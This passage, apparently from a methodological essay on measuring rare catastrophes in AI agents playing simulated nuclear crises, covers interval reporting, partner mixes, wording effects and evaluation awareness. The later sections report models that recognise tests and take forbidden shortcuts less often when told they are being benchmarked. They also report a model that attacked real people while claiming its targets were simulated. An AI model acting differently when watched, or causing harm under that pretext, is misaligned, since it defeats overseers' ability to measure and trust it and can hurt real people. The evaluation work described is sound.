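A percentage alone doesn't show whether a rate of 0.2% came from 20 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes or from 2 in 1,000, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.72%. The number of unfinished episodes also belongs in the report, because they can easily outnumber the catastrophes. If 100 of the 10,000 episodes had crashed, and all of them would have ended in mutual destruction, the true count would be 120 instead of 20.

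The welfare line is the only one that reflects how much the agents lose in a catastrophe. Leaving out the worst partner would hide that the risk with some partners is 20 times the average. The number of partners matters too, since a worst rate of 4% is more reassuring if the evaluator tried 2,000 partners than if they tried 20. The search found nothing worse than the scripted partners, which is mildly reassuring after five long training runs but would mean little after one short run. The report also has to state the restriction on the co-player, because a co-player that could launch first would produce a catastrophe rate of 100% with any agent.

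Readers who think the simulator exaggerates accidents need the catastrophes split by cause to correct the rate. The split also shows how imprecisely the test measures deliberate destruction, since 5 deliberate cases in 10,000 episodes give an interval of 0.02% to 0.12%.

The line on access follows Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by the independent evaluator METR. They state at the top that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but without the statement readers could not tell whether it had.

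### Two systems that trade places

Suppose a second agent, system B, has a catastrophe rate of 0.3% with every partner, hair-trigger or not.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean welfare | 7.98 | 6.97 |
| Overall catastrophe rate | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| CVaR at 10% | −10.2 | −20.3 |
| CVaR at 1% | −192 | −293 |
| CVaR at 0.1% | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Catastrophe rate with the worst partner | 4% | 0.3% |

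A has the better mean and overall rate, and B is far safer with the worst partner. If h is the share of hair-trigger partners, A's overall rate is 0.04 × h, while B's is always 0.003. The two are equal when

0.04 × h = 0.003, which gives h = 0.075, or 7.5%.

| Share of hair-trigger partners | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 7.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
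| 20% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A's lead therefore disappears if hair-trigger partners are only 1.5 times as common as the evaluator assumed, or 7.5% instead of 5%. An evaluator who estimated the 5% by finding 10 hair-trigger partners in a sample of 200 could not rule this out, because the exact interval for the share runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. Running more crisis episodes would not narrow that interval. To bring its upper end below 7.5%, the evaluator would have to classify more than 400 partners, assuming the sample still showed 5%.

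Even with the right share, the difference in overall rates is hard to detect. If the evaluator runs 10,000 plain episodes with each system, there is a 7% chance that A has more catastrophes than B. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, the evaluator needs about 39,000 episodes per system. By contrast, a few hundred episodes per system against a hair-trigger partner are enough to show that A is worse against that partner.

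### Which figure to rely on

The overall rate is the right figure for someone who will face a known mix of partners and wants as few catastrophes as possible. Only this figure, of the three, gives an expected number of catastrophes, which is 2 per 1,000 encounters for A and 3 for B. But it depends on the mix, and it averages over people who face very different risks. A user of system A who deals with the same hair-trigger partner every week gets no benefit from the 95% of partners that are safe.

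The overall rate can sometimes be used even when the mix is uncertain. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that hair-trigger partners make up 3% of the population and a 20% chance that they make up 30%, the average share is 8.4%. A's expected rate is then 0.34%, so B is the better choice, although A would probably be safer.

CVaR is most useful when catastrophes differ in severity, because a catastrophe rate counts them all equally. With only two possible outcomes, CVaR provides no information beyond the mean in this comparison.

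CVaR can also mislead someone who is worried about a change in partners. A's mean welfare would fall to −30.4 if all partners were hair-trigger, while B's is 6.97 with every possible mix. Yet CVaR at 5% makes B look more vulnerable. As shown earlier, it is a lower limit on mean welfare if no partner becomes more than 20 times as common as assumed, and that limit is −30.4 for A and −50.6 for B. B's limit is lower only because CVaR also counts bad luck within episodes.

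If we first average welfare with each partner and then take the mean over the worst tenth of partners, the order of A and B reverses, with −10.2 for A and 6.97 for B. But this method needs enough episodes with each partner to get a reliable average.

The worst-partner rate is the best guide when nobody knows the mix of partners, when a hostile party can choose which partner the agent meets, or when a single catastrophe would be intolerable. But it doesn't account for how common each partner is. If only one partner in 10,000 were hair-trigger, B would still have the better worst-partner rate, even though A's overall rate would be 750 times lower than B's.

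For A and B, the most useful single figure is probably the break-even share of 7.5%. The evaluator can calculate it without knowing the mix, and readers can compare it with the share they expect to encounter.

### Wording and repeated runs

The interval in the model report covers only sampling error within the stated reference distribution. That distribution contains a single wording of the crisis, and other wordings may have different rates. Suppose half of all reasonable wordings have a catastrophe rate of 0.05% and the other half 0.35%, for an average of 0.2%. A test of 10,000 episodes with one wording would typically produce an interval of either 0.02% to 0.12% or 0.24% to 0.49%, neither of which contains the average.

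*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) measured how much such details affect the advice language models give on nuclear policy. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers randomized the order of the options on every run.

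| Result in the escalation scenarios | All models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| All five runs gave the same answer | 43% of prompts | 25% (DeepSeek) to 72% (Gemini) |
| Some runs chose a nuclear option and others did not | 24% of prompts | 13% (Gemini) to 42% (DeepSeek) |

These answers were less stable than those in *GT-HarmBench*, where 92% of runs matched the most common outcome. The equivalent figure here is at most about 82%, because four or more runs agreed on only 67% of prompts. Having five options instead of two may explain part of the difference.

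A single run per prompt would therefore misrepresent many of these models. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. Consistent answers aren't necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of responses.

The country that the models advised had a larger effect than adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, and did not significantly lower it for any model.

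In the study by Jensen and colleagues, each model gave one piece of advice and nobody responded, so the agents did not interact. Most of the nuclear answers were threats. For both reasons, the results provide no catastrophe rate, but they give reason to expect that a rate measured with one country and one wording will not hold for other countries or wordings.

As with partners, an evaluator can draw a new wording for every episode or treat each wording as a cluster when calculating the interval. Jensen and colleagues treat scenarios as clusters, averaging within each one before they compare models. They also tally refusals and unusable answers instead of dropping them.

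### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. Simulated nuclear crises are probably easier to recognise than most tests, since few real users ask a chatbot to command a nuclear arsenal. The co-players may also suspect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in recognising tests, and that DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a scenario was likely fictional.

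Recognising the test could make a system's measured catastrophe rate much lower than its rate in real use. Suppose system A recognises the test in 90% of episodes and never strikes when it does. A measured rate of 0.2% would then correspond to 2% in real use. Running more episodes would narrow the interval around 0.2% without correcting this error.

There is some evidence for such an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one environment. If it holds more widely, it also affects comparisons, because the bias does not cancel out when one system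 reacts to the test much more strongly than the other.

Agents can also behave less safely in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective shifted results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the named objective was correct. In a crisis game, an agent that thinks it is being tested on strategic skill might escalate more than it would in a real crisis. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews other experiments and finds mixed evidence, with little effect in some open-weight models and safer behaviour in others.

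Counting the episodes in which an agent mentions a test is not enough. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such counts are only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. The counts also don't show how much the suspicion affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

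A more informative check is to run the same crisis with and without a statement of the test's purpose. Catastrophes will usually be too rare to compare, so the evaluator can compare how often each version reaches high alert. If the rates differ clearly, the report should give both and warn that they may not apply to real use.

Discarding catastrophes in which the agent said it was in a simulation would be a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

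### Partners that change after deployment

A report describes only the co-players that existed when the evaluator ran the test. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the model versions they tested, and a co-player built on a language model may change whenever its developer releases an update. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, writes that Ion Stoica and colleagues use the term "model gap" for the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those met in use.

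Such changes can reverse the comparison of A and B. If the share of hair-trigger partners grows from 5% by one percentage point a month, it reaches the break-even share of 7.5% after two and a half months, and A then becomes the more dangerous system. If an update to these partners doubles A's catastrophe rate with them to 8%, the break-even share falls to 3.75%, and A is already more dangerous at a 5% share.

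The tested agent may cause some of the change in its partners. If it tends to give in to threats, people will have a reason to deploy partners that threaten it. A test with frozen partners cannot show this effect, but an evaluator can simulate it by letting users copy the strategies that perform best, as Willis and colleagues did.

After deployment, waiting for catastrophes is a slow and harmful way to detect a change in the mix of partners. If the share of hair-trigger partners doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected number of catastrophes in 1,000 encounters rises from 2 to 4, but there is a 14% chance of seeing 4 or more even if the share has not changed. The expected number of encounters with hair-trigger partners rises from 50 to 100, an increase too large to mistake for chance. The operator of system A should therefore monitor the mix of partners, provided that hair-trigger partners can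 be recognised by harmless behaviour, such as how they react to an ambiguous move. The original report can help by stating the model versions, the test dates and the share of hair-trigger partners at which its conclusion would change.

### Signs of an unreliable tail figure

A reader should distrust a reported tail figure if:

- the report gives a percentage without the number of catastrophes and episodes behind it
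- the evaluator chose the threshold for a catastrophe after seeing the results
- a test without catastrophes appears as a rate of zero, with no upper bound
- thousands of episodes come from a few partners or a single wording, and the interval treats them as independent
- one or two heavily weighted episodes supply most of the estimate
- the worst-partner rate comes without the number of partners, or a failed search without its objective and budget
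- refusals and crashed episodes are missing from the count
- nobody checked whether the agents act differently when they know the purpose of the test
- the developer could edit or veto the report, and the report does not mention it.
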